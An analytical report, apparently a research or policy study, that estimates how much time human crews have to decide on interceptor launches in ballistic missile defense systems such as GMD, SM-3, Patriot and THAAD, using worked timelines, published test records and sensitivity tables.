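- The interceptor averages 5 km/s from launch to intercept. Its top speed is about 7.2 km/s, but it starts from rest, and gravity slows it as it climbs.
- One interceptor is enough, orders arrive instantly, and the Earth's rotation makes no difference.

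The orbital equations then give the warhead's distance from Fort Greely at each moment, and dividing by 5 km/s gives the fly-out time.

| Interceptor launch | Distance to intercept point | Fly-out time | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 6 (earliest) | 3,100 km | 10½ minutes | Minute 16½ |
| Minute 16 | 2,400 km | 8 minutes | Minute 24 |
| Minute 21 (latest) | 3,400 km | 11 minutes | Minute 32 |

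With the latest useful intercept at minute 32, the decision window is

W = L − F − S = 32 − 11 − 6 = 15 minutes

At minute 32, the warhead is still eight minutes from Boston, but it is moving away from Alaska nearly as fast as the interceptor can follow. Delaying the intercept until minute 36 would therefore push back the latest possible launch by less than a minute.

The interceptor's average speed is the least certain assumption. At 4 km/s the window would be about 12 minutes, and at 6 km/s it would be nearly 18.

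### A published timeline for comparison

The National Research Council committee published a second-by-second timeline for a similar attack, by a solid-fuel missile flying from the Middle East to the U.S. East Coast in 2,050 seconds (about 34 minutes). The defense used interceptors based in Poland and Maine, of a faster-burning design that the committee had proposed and the United States has not built.

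The committee did not calculate a window for a single site, but its scenarios include interceptor launches from Maine as early as 720 seconds after the missile's launch and as late as 1,746 seconds. This 17-minute span is close to the 15 minutes in the Boston example. The span comes later in the flight because interceptors from Maine meet the warhead head-on near its target, while those from Alaska have to chase it. The assumed interceptor speed also looks reasonable, since one of the committee's interceptors, with a top speed of about 6 km/s, averages about 4.5 km/s over the 609 seconds it takes to reach a warhead 2,770 km away.

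In the timeline, the first interceptor launches from Poland 10 seconds after the missile's engines burn out, which leaves little time to deliberate. After each miss, radars take 30 seconds to check whether a threatening object has survived, and then the next interceptor launches. This schedule allows the defense four shots, one after another.

The committee then tested what would happen if the defense waited an extra two minutes after each intercept attempt before launching again. The delays add up, so the third launch slips by more than five minutes, but the defense still gets all four shots:

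| Shot | Planned launch | Launch with delays | Intercept with delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from Poland | 190 s | 190 s | 516 s |
| Second, from Poland | 546 s | 666 s | 931 s |
| Third, from Maine | 772 s | 1,081 s | 1,525 s |
| Fourth, from Maine | 1,411 s | 1,675 s | 1,811 s |

In that design, an officer could therefore have two and a half minutes after each miss to review the evidence and decide whether to fire again. The delay weakens the second shot because the interceptor has to chase the warhead from behind and hits it at 4.8 km/s instead of 8.6 km/s. With a three-minute delay, the closing speed drops to 1.7 km/s, which the committee thought might be too slow to destroy the warhead.

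Losing radars would hurt the defense more than slow decisions would. Without the forward radar in Azerbaijan, the earliest possible launch moves from 190 seconds to 474. If the radar at Fylingdales in England is also out, no interceptor can launch until 1,373 seconds, and losing a third radar delays the first launch to 1,481 seconds. That leaves less than four and a half minutes before the last workable launch from Maine, at about 1,746 seconds.

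### Waiting for a better look

At minute 6, the crew in the Boston example knows where the threat cloud is going but may not know which object in it is the warhead. In the Washington Examiner's *North Korea's big nuke doesn't scare the 100th Missile Defense Brigade*, Lieutenant Colonel Tim Biart of the brigade, which operates GMD, called the radar's view "a fuzzy picture" that gets clearer.

The Long Range Discrimination Radar at Clear, Alaska, is meant to give a clearer view of incoming objects. The Space Force accepted it for operational use in December 2025, according to CSIS. In the Boston example, the warhead doesn't rise above the radar's horizon until about minute 14. A commander who wanted two minutes of the radar's data before firing would have to wait until minute 16, which cuts the decision window from 15 minutes to 5.

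The alternative is to fire early and keep observing the target. The brigade's commander, Colonel Michael Hatfield, told the Washington Examiner that his crews can do this by sending the interceptors updates as the picture improves. Boeing also places "refinement of target track" after the interceptor's launch. In that case, radars and computers identify the warhead while the interceptor is in flight.

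The National Research Council committee strongly favored firing early. It wanted radars and the interceptor's infrared sensor to watch the cloud together for more than 100 seconds before impact, and it blamed GMD's lack of this capability on a reluctance to launch before having high confidence about the targets. Its proposed kill vehicle would also have accepted override commands from the ground, letting people keep some control after launch.

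GMD is less suited to this method. Its current kill vehicles have the targets in view for only about a minute and, according to the American Physical Society, have limited ability to receive and use data from other sensors. Firing early therefore relies more on a small onboard computer, but it is still the only way to leave time for a second attempt.

### Time for a second shot

Under shoot-look-shoot, the defense fires, checks the result, and fires again only if the first shot missed. In the Boston example, an interceptor launched at minute 6 reaches the warhead at minute 16½. The last useful launch is at minute 21, so the crew has four and a half minutes to assess the first shot and order another.

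The more time the crew spends on the first decision, the less it has for the second. If assessment takes 30 seconds and the second decision takes no time, the first interceptor must launch by about minute 12, which leaves 6 minutes for the first decision instead of 15. Reserving 2 minutes for a person to make the second decision moves the launch deadline to about minute 9 and leaves 3 minutes for the first decision.

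Even with enough time, the crew might not learn much from the "look". The Missile Defense Agency has put 22 sensor packages on commercial satellites to detect the flash of an intercept. The American Physical Society panel thought the sensors might distinguish a destroyed warhead from a destroyed balloon, but was less sure they could tell a warhead from a piece of the booster, so an officer could see a flash and still not know whether to fire again.

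The United States has never tested GMD in shoot-look-shoot mode. According to the panel, crews would instead fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be the warhead. The War Zone's *This is exactly how the latest ballistic missile defense test worked* reports at least two interceptors per incoming threat, a practice adopted after the kill vehicle's mixed test results.

Simple probability shows why crews would fire so many. If each interceptor has an independent chance p of destroying the target, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

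P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

GMD interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests, so each has about a 55 percent chance of a hit if combat resembles the tests. The chance that at least one hits would then be about 80 percent with two interceptors, 96 percent with four and 98 percent with five. The real chances could be much lower, because extra interceptors don't help if they all share a design flaw or home in on the same decoy.

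GMD's practice is to fire a salvo of four interceptors at each object, so 44 interceptors are enough for 11 objects. If the crew could instead fire up to four one at a time and stop after a hit (shoot-look-shoot), it would use an average of about 1.7 per object, and 44 would cover about 25. But a salvo makes human control easier because it needs only one decision, which a person can make at any point in the window, while shoot-look-shoot may need four, each with its own deadline.

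### More missiles, nearer targets

In a salvo, GMD would probably run out of interceptors before an officer ran out of time to decide, which weakens the case for automation. An officer with 15 minutes for one missile would have 90 seconds each for ten. The present force can engage at most eleven objects at four interceptors each, which still leaves more than 80 seconds per decision. If each missile releases several convincing decoys, two or three missiles could use up all the interceptors.

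The National Research Council estimated that tracking and imaging one target takes 3.2 to 6.4 percent of an X-band radar's time, which limits the radar to roughly 15 to 30 targets at once.

Each planned Next Generation Interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, so the same number of launches could engage more objects. CSIS reports a $17 billion contract for 20 interceptors, with a flight test planned for 2029.

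The decision window also shrinks when the interceptor has farther to fly. A missile aimed at Hawaii flies about 7,400 km and arrives after about 32 minutes. Fort Greely is far from its path, so an interceptor averaging 5 km/s would need about 16 minutes to reach a point just short of the islands. If the intercept has to happen by minute 30, the window is 30 − 16 − 6 = 8 minutes, about half the figure for Boston. The committee recommended using Aegis interceptors to defend Hawaii.

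Alaska is even closer to North Korea, but having the interceptors nearby makes up for much of the lost time. The interceptors can't hit anything too close to their base, because the booster has to finish burning and the kill vehicle has to separate and find its target. The National Research Council calls this area the interceptor's "dead zone". GMD can now shrink it by firing only two of the booster's three stages, which releases the kill vehicle sooner. A Boeing executive told The War Zone that this widens the "window of opportunity" for an intercept.

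An attacker can also shorten the flight by launching the missile on a lower trajectory. The National Research Council found that low trajectories from North Korea would leave Fort Greely itself less well defended than the committee wanted, even with its improved interceptors.

In all these cases, a slow decision weakens the defense even if it comes before the deadline. The National Research Council lists delays in weapons release authorization among the factors that reduce the area a GMD interceptor can reach, and it recommends quicker launch decisions and faster-burning boosters.

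### Medium-range missiles

The Navy's SM-3 and Israel's Arrow 3 also destroy warheads above the atmosphere, and crews have used both in combat. They usually target missiles of much shorter range than those GMD was built to stop.

The same calculation works for a missile with a range of 1,500 km, roughly the distance from central Iran to Israel. The missile burns for about two minutes, climbs to about 350 km and lands about 12 minutes after launch. If the first firing solution comes a minute after burnout, as in the Boston example, it comes at minute 3.

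The National Research Council puts the SM-3's top speed at about half that of a GMD interceptor, so we assume its average speed is also half, or 2.5 km/s. A ship near the target intercepts the warhead at an altitude of 200 km, about 100 seconds before it would land. The interceptor travels about 350 km, which takes about 2¼ minutes, so W = 10¼ − 2¼ − 3 = 5 minutes.

The ship's position and the sensors available can change this considerably:

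| Engagement | First firing solution (S) | Latest intercept (L) | Fly-out time (F) | Decision window (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile to Boston, interceptor in Alaska | 6 min | 32 min | 11 min | 15 min |
| Same, waiting for the radar at Clear | 16 min | 32 min | 11 min | 5 min |
| Missile to Hawaii, interceptor in Alaska | 6 min | 30 min | 16 min | 8 min |
| 1,500 km missile, ship near the target | 3 min | 10¼ min | 2¼ min | 5 min |
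| Same, ship 500 km to one side | 3 min | 10¼ min | 4 min | 3¼ min |
| Ship near the target, no track until minute 6 | 6 min | 10¼ min | 2¼ min | 2 min |

The last row represents a ship that has to wait for its own radar to find the warhead. Aegis ships can avoid some of that wait by launching on a track from another ship or a land-based radar, a method called launch-on-remote. The National Research Council found that with a capable forward radar, a defender could commit interceptors to these shorter engagements soon after the missile's engines burn out. But the SM-3's small kill vehicle can't correct its course as much as GMD's can, so the ship needs a more accurate track before it fires.

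Arrow 3 batteries are on land, close to the cities they protect, so the case of the ship near the target is a fair approximation for them. Doubling the interceptor's average speed to 5 km/s would add only a little over a minute of decision time, because fly-out takes up so little of the 12-minute flight. Cueing from a forward sensor can add much more.

Shoot-look-shoot is nearly impossible in these engagements. An interceptor launched from near the target at minute 3 would reach the warhead just before minute 8, which is the deadline for launching a second one. The defender can instead fire two interceptors at once or leave the second attempt to a terminal defense such as THAAD or Patriot.

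The number of incoming missiles also matters more here than in GMD. The U.S. Army expects that an attack could include dozens of intercontinental missiles but hundreds of short-range ones. If 30 medium-range missiles arrive together, a five-minute window allows only 10 seconds for each, so the crew would probably have to approve intercepts for all of them at once.

### Interceptors in orbit

The Pentagon and its contractors have also discussed using space-based interceptors against warheads in midcourse. Two MIT physicists criticized the idea in *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (Defense One, February 2026). They estimate that an interceptor would have perhaps 15 minutes to reach its target, compared with less than three in the boost phase, so the defense would need fewer satellites to keep one or two within range of each target.

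Because midcourse defense has more time, allowing for a human decision would require a much smaller increase in interceptors than in boost-phase defense. Under the scaling rule from boost-phase defense, the number of interceptors needed is inversely proportional to the square of the time they have to fly. Using 30 seconds of a 15-minute window for a decision would increase the constellation by about 7 percent, while the same delay would more than double it against a fast-burning missile in the boost phase. Even two minutes would add only about a third. The rule is rough at such long distances, but the difference is too large for that to matter.

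The drawback is that the missile has time to release decoys. The physicists argue that these systems can't distinguish warheads from decoys, whether the interceptors are on the ground or in space, and that trying to hit every object would vastly increase the number of interceptors needed in orbit. By the same rough rule, five times the flight time reduces the number of interceptors needed per target by a factor of about 25. A missile that released 24 convincing decoys with its warhead would present 25 targets and cancel the entire saving.

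The defender would also have to replace the satellites about every ten years. GMD's ground-based interceptors already allow minutes for a decision, and they face the same decoys but do not need to be in orbit.

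## Calculated decision time in terminal defense

Interceptors in terminal defenses such as Patriot and THAAD fly only a short distance, but they must reach the missile before it lands. By the calculations below, a Patriot crew relying on its own radar might have about 10 seconds to decide whether to fire at a missile with a range of 500 km. A THAAD crew facing the same missile might have a minute and a half. If the Patriot crew received the track from THAAD's radar, it could have more than two minutes.

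### How the two systems engage a falling missile

Patriot is the lower tier. A battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a control station with two consoles, one for an officer and one for an enlisted operator. In the sequence that the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System* describes, the radar detects and tracks an object, the control station identifies it as unknown, friendly or hostile, and the station's computer sends the launch command. Besides automatic mode, Patriot has a semiautomatic mode in which the operators select and engage each target themselves, according to the Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987).

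Patriot's PAC-3 interceptors steer by tilting their bodies against the air, so they have to intercept missiles low in the atmosphere. Wright and Tracy estimate in *Hypersonic Weapons* (2023) that the original PAC-3 flies at up to 1.4 km/s and the newer PAC-3 MSE at up to 1.8 km/s. The original reaches altitudes of a little over 20 km and the MSE a little over 30 km.

THAAD, the upper tier, has an interceptor that reaches about Mach 9 (roughly 2.7 km/s) and works at altitudes between 40 and 150 km. Below 40 km, the air would heat the interceptor's infrared sensor too much. A missile with a range under 160 km normally peaks below 40 km, so only Patriot can engage it.

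The U.S. Army's *Theater High Altitude Area Defense System*, a manual chapter that predates THAAD's deployment, describes a system in which computers perform most of the tasks. The radar predicts where each missile will land to determine whether it is a threat. The software then finds the first, last and best opportunities to shoot, assigns launchers and schedules the intercepts. After the commitment to fire, the software calculates the final trajectory and monitors the launch time.

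### A worked window for a Patriot crew

Suppose a missile with a range of 500 km is falling at about 45 degrees toward a target right beside a Patriot battery, and nobody has warned the crew. The calculation needs five inputs, and most of them are guesses:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's speed | 2 km/s | Close to the published burnout speed for this range; ignores drag |
| Distance at which Patriot's radar first sees it | 100 km | Guess |
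| System reaction time, from first sight to ready to fire | 10 s | Guess |
| Closest acceptable intercept | 20 km away, 14 km up | Guess, within the published altitude estimates |
| Interceptor's average speed | 1 km/s | Guess, from the estimated top speed of 1.4 km/s |

The Army does not publish the figures needed to replace these guesses. Its 1987 manual refers readers to a classified companion volume for Patriot's performance. The minimum intercept altitude is partly a policy choice, because a lower intercept drops more debris, and perhaps a live warhead, on the people below.

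With all times counted from the moment the radar first sees the missile, the decision window is

W = (R − d)/v − d/u − S

where R is the detection distance, d is the distance to the intercept point, v is the missile's speed, u is the interceptor's average speed and S is the reaction time. The missile takes 40 seconds to cover the 80 km to the intercept point. The interceptor needs 20 seconds to get there, so

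W = 40 − 20 − 10 = 10 seconds

The missile would land 50 seconds after the radar first detects it. The firing solution is ready 40 seconds before impact, and the interceptor can usefully launch until 30 seconds before impact. This leaves a person 10 seconds to decide.

The time to decide depends heavily on how well the equipment performs. If the radar detects the missile at 150 km and the system reacts in 5 seconds, the crew has 40 seconds to decide. If the radar detects it at 80 km and the other guesses are right, the crew has no time. Public information therefore doesn't show whether an unwarned Patriot crew has time to decide, but it suggests the crew has well under a minute.

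The same arithmetic explains why Patriot protects such a small area. If the missile is aimed at a town 20 km to one side of the battery, the interceptor has to fly 28 km instead of 20, and the time left to decide shrinks to less than a second. A battery that fires automatically could barely protect the town. If the crew takes 10 seconds to decide, the battery can protect only what is next to it. This is consistent with Wright and Tracy's estimate that such interceptors can defend an area a few tens of kilometers in radius. South Korea therefore uses its Patriots to guard individual sites such as airfields, ports and command centers, according to 38 North's *Ballistic Missile Defense in South Korea*.

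### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of this table changes one input and leaves the others as they were:

| Change | Decision window |
|---|---|
| None | 10 s |
| Radar first sees the warhead at 80 km | 0 s |
| Radar first sees the warhead at 56 km | None; 12 s too late |
| Missile arrives at 1.5 km/s | 23 s |
| Missile arrives at 2.5 km/s | 2 s |
| Missile arrives at 3 km/s | None; 3 s too late |
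| Missile maneuvers, adding 5 s of tracking | 5 s |
| Interceptor averages 1.3 km/s | 15 s |
| Crew accepts an intercept 10 km away, 7 km up | 25 s |

Radar detects a smaller warhead at a shorter distance, but that distance changes slowly with size. Because the strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, a warhead that reflects a tenth as much is visible at 56 percent of the original distance. This reduction rules out an intercept at 14 km, but the battery could let the missile fall to 7 km and still intercept it, with 3 seconds to decide.

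Intercepting the missile at a lower altitude adds more decision time than using a faster interceptor. The missile takes longer to reach the intercept point and the interceptor has less distance to cover, so each kilometer closer to the battery adds 1.5 seconds. A commander could use that time to let a person decide, but the lower intercept increases the danger on the ground and leaves no margin for a second shot.

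A faster missile covers the same 80 km sooner and leaves the crew less time to decide, with none left at about 2.7 km/s. Medium-range missiles can arrive faster than that, so a Patriot battery without advance warning would have to fire automatically and intercept the missile at a lower altitude, unless its radar could detect the missile from more than 100 km away.

If a missile maneuvers before the interceptor launches, the computer needs more time to work out where it is going and whether it threatens anything the battery is defending. The 5 seconds in the table are a guess. If the missile maneuvers after the interceptor launches, the crew has already made its decision, and the interceptor has to follow the turn by itself. No person could contribute during the engagement that *Unified Estimation-Guidance Framework Based on Bayesian Decision Theory* (2026) simulates. It lasts three seconds,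 the interceptor and its target both fly at 2.5 km/s, and the interceptor's sensor takes 100 readings per second.

More decision time wouldn't help if the interceptor can't turn sharply enough. Wright and Tracy explain that an interceptor needs two to three times its target's sideways acceleration to hit it reliably. At a given altitude, the sideways acceleration a vehicle can achieve grows with the square of its speed. They find that a PAC-3 MSE must therefore fly at least about as fast as a wedge-shaped hypersonic glider to meet this requirement. A glider still moving at 2 km/s could evade a 1.8 km/s interceptor no matter how quickly the crew fired.

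A 2023 opinion article in C4ISRNET argued that the hypersonic weapons in development for conventional use slow down enough as they glide and dive for advanced Patriots to intercept them. Drag also delays a missile's arrival, so the constant 2 km/s in the example slightly understates the crew's time.

### THAAD against the same missile

THAAD has to intercept the missile earlier than Patriot does, but its radar has a much longer range. EBSCO's *Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD)* puts the radar's maximum range at about 1,000 km. Wright and Tracy estimate that ground-based radars could detect hypersonic gliders at 400 km or more. A cautious guess for the detection range against a small warhead is 300 km. A missile with a 500 km range comes that close about 180 seconds before impact, while it is still climbing slightly.

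Allowing the same 10 seconds for the system to react, the firing solution is ready 170 seconds before impact. If the intercept has to happen above 50 km, to leave a margin over the 40 km floor, the deadline is 36 seconds before impact. The missile is then about 74 km from the battery, and an interceptor averaging 2 km/s needs 37 seconds to reach it. The last useful launch is therefore 73 seconds before impact, and

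W = 170 − 73 = 97 seconds

If the radar instead detects the missile at 400 km, the window is nearly three minutes. The average speed and detection distance are guesses, as they were for Patriot, but moderate errors in them don't eliminate THAAD's window.

The Army's manual calls for shoot-look-shoot where feasible, which would use up nearly all of this time. An interceptor launched as early as possible would meet the missile about 87 seconds before impact, at an altitude of roughly 100 km. If it takes 10 seconds to assess the result by radar, 4 seconds remain to order a second launch. Under the manual, the system re-engages immediately after a miss if a second intercept is still possible. A crew can have a minute and a half to decide if it plans only one shot, but keeping time for a second shot leaves almost no time to decide on either.

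Decoys can also shorten the time the crew has to decide. Wright and Tracy note that decoys could keep THAAD from identifying the warhead in time to intercept it above 40 km. If drag doesn't clearly separate the decoys from the warhead until they fall to 80 km, only 64 seconds remain before impact, and the last chance to launch for an intercept at 50 km passed 9 seconds earlier. For an intercept at 40 km, the minimum altitude, the crew has about 7 seconds to decide.

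THAAD's longer reach lets it protect a much larger area. World Politics Review's *What the THAAD Missile Defense System Can—and Can't—Do in South Korea* puts the radius of that area at about 200 km. According to 38 North's *Two Illustrative Layered Defense Deployments*, a single battery near Cheongju could in principle defend most of South Korea against missiles from the far north of North Korea, assuming they take the path that needs the least energy. North Korea could fire them on a flatter path, which would shift the defended area south by 90 to 100 km and open gaps that might require a second battery.

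### Deciding before the terminal phase begins

In this example, the terminal phase starts about 88 seconds before impact, when the missile falls below an altitude of 100 km. By then the THAAD crew has had a firing solution for more than 80 seconds, so it could already have made most of its decision. The unwarned Patriot crew doesn't see the missile until it is well inside the atmosphere.

Cueing can move the Patriot crew's decision earlier too. A battery that knows where to look can concentrate its radar on a small patch of sky and pick up the missile farther away, perhaps at 150 km instead of 100. A forward radar can do more if its track is accurate enough to serve as Patriot's firing solution. The table gives the main events in seconds before impact:

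| Event | Patriot alone | Patriot, cued to 150 km | Patriot, using THAAD's track | THAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sight of the missile | 50 | 75 | 180 | 180 |
| First firing solution | 40 | 65 | 170 | 170 |
| Last useful launch | 30 | 30 | 30 | 73 |
| Latest intercept | 10 | 10 | 10 | 36 |
| **Decision window** | **10 s** | **35 s** | **140 s** | **97 s** |

Patriot has the longest window when it uses THAAD's track, because THAAD detects the missile early and Patriot can launch late. At the start of those 140 seconds, the missile is still too far away for Patriot to launch, but the crew can classify it and approve the engagement. The battery can then hold its fire until the missile comes within range, and the crew could withdraw its approval before then.

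A satellite provides even earlier warning but less precise information. Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* reproduces an Army timeline for missiles fired by Iraq. For an Al Hussein, a longer-range version of the Scud, the timeline allows about 20 seconds to detect the launch, 70 seconds to profile the missile and broadcast the warning, and another 20 seconds to estimate the area of impact. The flight takes six to seven minutes, so the estimate is ready four to five minutes before impact.

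An infrared satellite loses track of a missile when the missile's engines stop, so it can't supply a firing solution. But a Patriot crew can learn from the satellite's data that an attack has begun, where it came from and roughly where it is headed. The crew then has fewer questions to answer when its radar finds the missile, although the formal decision window does not get longer.

The shorter-range Al Samoud and Ababil-100 fly for only three to four minutes. The timeline allows about 40 seconds for the missile to clear the horizon and appear on the military's data network, and 20 more to get the best track. People then take about 40 seconds to assess the track and issue a warning, and a pager alert takes another 30. Troops at the threatened base should have had one to two minutes to react, but according to the slide, they got 30 to 45 seconds. A Patriot crew doesn't depend on pagers, but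 a similar chain of human relays would use up most of the time a good cue provides.

The equipment alone can make such relays necessary. According to the Army's early THAAD manual, satellite launch warnings arrived on a laptop that was not connected to the battery's tactical software, so the person watching it was supposed to telephone the operators.

Longer windows also give a crew more chance to catch a false track. Postol, an MIT physicist, suggested that two Patriot radars could together create such a track. A pulse from one radar bounces off an aircraft and reaches the other radar slightly late, so the aircraft appears to be farther away. A delay of 0.1 milliseconds would put the false object 15 km beyond the real one. In Postol's example, the object matches the altitude, speed and descent of a falling Al Samoud for some 20 seconds. He offered this as a possible explanation for the false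 missiles that crews saw in Iraq in 2003, when Patriots also shot down friendly aircraft. Such an object could look like a missile for the whole of a 10-second window, but a crew with 35 seconds might see it stop matching a missile's path.

Recent testimony fits the cued cases better than the unwarned one. According to The War Zone, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the Patriot crews defending Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025 knew they would have "approximately two minutes, 120 seconds to either succeed or fail". They had already received orders to point their batteries north. Caine didn't specify when the two minutes start. If they run from first sight to impact, the crews would have about 80 seconds to decide, after subtracting 10 seconds for the system to react and the last 30 seconds before impact, when a launch would be too late.

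Cues also depend on the attack coming from the expected direction. 38 North's *Some Significant Caveats* notes that South Korea's missile defense radars face north and would not detect a missile launched from a submarine off the coast. Without another sensor covering that direction, a crew that normally has two minutes to decide could have no time.

### Several missiles at once

If ten missiles arrive together in the cued Patriot case, the two operators have the same 35 seconds for all of them, or 3.5 seconds per missile.

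The time between missiles matters as much as their number. Suppose the crew needs 8 seconds for each decision, an invented figure, and the missiles arrive 5 seconds apart. The crew falls 3 seconds further behind with each missile. With a 35-second window, it decides on the tenth missile just in time and misses the eleventh. If all the missiles arrived together, it would get through only four. Without a cue, the window is 10 seconds, and the crew would miss the second missile even if it arrived 5 seconds after the first. If the missiles came at least 8 seconds apart, the crew could keep up indefinitely with either window.

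These figures are probably optimistic because they leave out the time the crew would spend switching between targets, rechecking earlier ones and watching for aircraft.

Unlike GMD, a Patriot battery can run short of decision time before it runs out of interceptors. Eight launchers with 16 PAC-3 interceptors each hold 128, enough to fire two at each of 64 missiles, though many batteries have fewer launchers or carry larger interceptors. 38 North estimates that more than about 20 simultaneous missiles would probably saturate THAAD's radar, because it would have to track 60 objects at once, presumably the 20 missiles and two interceptors for each. A THAAD crew that judged 20 missiles one by one in the 97-second window would have less than 5 seconds for each, so it would be under severe pressure even before the radar reached its limit.

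More batteries would divide the work among more crews, if they agreed which crew would engage which missile. Software can also take over the sorting. Under the Army's THAAD manual, crews prepare for battle by entering priorities and rules for avoiding saturation, which the system then uses to manage the engagement. A crew could then approve engaging a group of missiles with matching tracks and spend its time on the few that look wrong. For a salvo of 20, the crew could spend 20 of the 97 seconds on each of three doubtful tracks and use the remaining 37 seconds to approve engaging the other 17 together.

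## Flight tests and experiments with operators

The calculations show how long a crew could have to decide, but not how well people would use the time. In flight tests, real crews operate real interceptors, although they expect the target. Laboratory experiments are further from combat, but they can show what people do when a computer recommends the wrong action.

### An intercept in September 2007

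In the GMD test of September 28, 2007, a target missile lifted off from Kodiak, Alaska, at 4:01 p.m. Eastern time, and military operators launched an interceptor from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California 17 minutes later, according to Boeing (2007). AFP's *US missile defense system scores intercept in test* (2007) puts the collision at 20:24 GMT, or 4:24 p.m. Eastern. The interceptor therefore flew for about six minutes and hit the mock warhead 23 minutes after the target's launch.

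Kruzel (2007) gives a different figure in an official account, *U.S. Missile Defense System on Target, Generals Say*, writing that radars tracked the target for 24 minutes before the interceptor launched. That figure probably describes the whole engagement. Lewis and Grego (2021), in *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests*, list the interceptor's launch at 1:18 p.m. in California, which matches Boeing's account.

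A launch at minute 17 would have been in time to stop the missile aimed at Boston in the earlier example, where the window runs from minute 6 to minute 21. But the test target flew a much shorter distance. In a similar test from Kodiak in 2008, the target had traveled 3,000 km when the interceptor hit it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Lt. Gen. O'Reilly From the Pentagon* (2008). On the path that needs the least energy, a missile with that range lands about 18 minutes after launch, only a minute after the 2007 crew fired. If the 2007 target flew about as far, it must have taken a higher path that kept it in flight longer.

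The slower path would have given the crew much more time. Suppose the first firing solution exists at minute 6, as in the Boston example, and the interceptor needs six minutes to reach the target. If the last useful intercept on the slower path comes at minute 23, the crew has 23 − 6 − 6 = 11 minutes to decide. On the faster path, with a last useful intercept at minute 16, the crew has only 4 minutes.

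The crew didn't necessarily spend those 11 minutes deciding. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing with Lt. Gen. Obering from the Pentagon* (2006), Lieutenant General Henry Obering, then director of the Missile Defense Agency, explained after a test that the agency gives the software an earliest and a latest moment to fire so that the intercept happens in a safe area. The best evidence about the human decision in 2007 comes from General Victor Renuart, the head of Northern Command, which held the authority to engage. Kruzel reported him as saying that officials there had ample time and adequate information.

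Accounts of three other tests give at least some of the times. The table counts them from the target's launch:

| Test | Interceptor launch | Intercept |
|---|---|---|
| October 2002 (prototype) | about 20 min | about 30 min |
| September 2007 | 17 min | 23 min |
| December 2008 | 19 min | 29 min |
| June 2014 | about 6 min | not given |

The 2002 times come from Foster, an Air Force public affairs sergeant. The Missile Defense Agency's *Missile Defense Flight Test Results in Successful Intercept* (2008) gives the 2008 launch times, and the Pentagon briefing gives the intercept time.

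The 2008 intercept time is hard to explain. Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, Obering's successor, said the intercept took place 1,300 km from "the launch point", presumably the interceptor's. To cover that distance in ten minutes, the interceptor would have had to average about 2.2 km/s, less than half the speed assumed in the Boston example. *Military Launches Most Complex Missile Defense Test to Date* (Baker, 2008) adds to the confusion because it puts the interceptor's launch about 30 minutes after the target's. An outside analyst wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *MDA Test Oddities* (2008) that the official statements were taking days to work through.

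The 2014 test is more useful for checking the calculations. *Missile Defense System Scores Hit in Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the interceptor left Vandenberg about six minutes after the target lifted off from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. The Boston example allows no earlier launch, so the assumption of a firing solution at minute 6 is realistic, at least when everyone is ready for the target.

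### Eleven hits in twenty tests

The American Physical Society counted 11 intercepts in 20 tests through December 2023. Manufacturers counted the December 2023 test as the program's 13th intercept, according to American Machinist's *Boeing, Raytheon Report Successful Missile Intercept* (2023). Two tests in Lewis and Grego's table probably account for the difference. In 2006 an interceptor struck its target a glancing blow, which the Missile Defense Agency scored as a hit and the Pentagon's testing office scored as "no kill". In 2019 the crew fired two interceptors at one target. The first hit the warhead, and the second hit another object, as planned. Counting the glancing blow and both 2019 hits gives 13.

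The count has probably not changed since then. Northrop Grumman's *A First and Last Flight Test* describes the December 2023 test as the last one scheduled for the program. The replacement interceptor had still not had its design review in August 2026, after motor problems had delayed it by 18 months (Novelly, 2026, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*). In 2025 the new radar at Clear, Alaska, tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile for the first time (Breaking Defense, 2025, *Missile Defense Agency's long-range radar tracks ICBM test target for first time*), but a tracking test doesn't count toward the intercept record.

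GMD has hit its target in all four tests since 2014, which is better than its overall record. If each test had a 55 percent chance of success, four hits in a row would happen about 9 percent of the time. The streak is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that GMD has improved.

None of the nine failures in the American Physical Society's count seems to have come from a crew's decision. According to Lewis and Grego, the kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster in three tests, the interceptor failed to launch in two, and guidance failed in two more. The other two were a sensor cooling failure and the glancing blow. The test record shows how often the equipment works after people have decided to use it, but almost nothing about whether they would decide correctly.

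### What a test crew already knows

Obering said in 2006 that the crew knew roughly when the target would launch but not its exact path. He thought surprise mattered less for GMD than for a mobile battery, because satellites would detect any launch and put the system on alert. That is a reasonable defense of the test as a trial of the equipment. But a crew that expects a target that afternoon doesn't have to decide whether the launch is an attack, which is the hardest question it would face in a real attack.

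The American Physical Society panel thinks realistic tests would need unannounced target launches. Such tests would show whether a crew notices the launch and responds promptly. They would be less useful for assessing judgment, because a crew that sees a missile rise from a test range in peacetime will probably guess that it is a target.

The tests are also easier than an attack in other ways. The panel found that only two used targets with intercontinental range, that every successful intercept happened while the sun lit the target brightly, and that GMD has never faced several attacking missiles at once. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Incremental Progress but No Realistic Capability* (2018) reports that after the first intercontinental-range test, in 2017, the agency's director told Congress that it was "an exact replica" of a North Korean attack. But Philip Coyle, a former head of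 Pentagon weapons testing, said in the Arms Control Association's *Anti-Missile System Destroys ICBM Target* that the target barely had intercontinental range and was slower than a missile flying from North Korea to Los Angeles.

In the 2008 test, five National Guard members at Fort Greely, Alaska, assessed the target as they would an enemy missile and coordinated the launch of an interceptor from California, according to the U.S. Army's *Soldiers intercept, destroy ballistic missile in space*. The test showed that a small crew could work through the steps with a distant launch site, but it couldn't show how they would react to an unexpected warning of nuclear war.

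The agency also has reasons to avoid surprising its crews. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, and the American Physical Society panel notes that the agency values success highly because tests are the most visible sign of what GMD can do. If a crew correctly held fire because it doubted the warning, the agency would be left without an intercept. Simulators can present hundreds of false alarms at lower cost.

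### The 2026 Golden Dome trials

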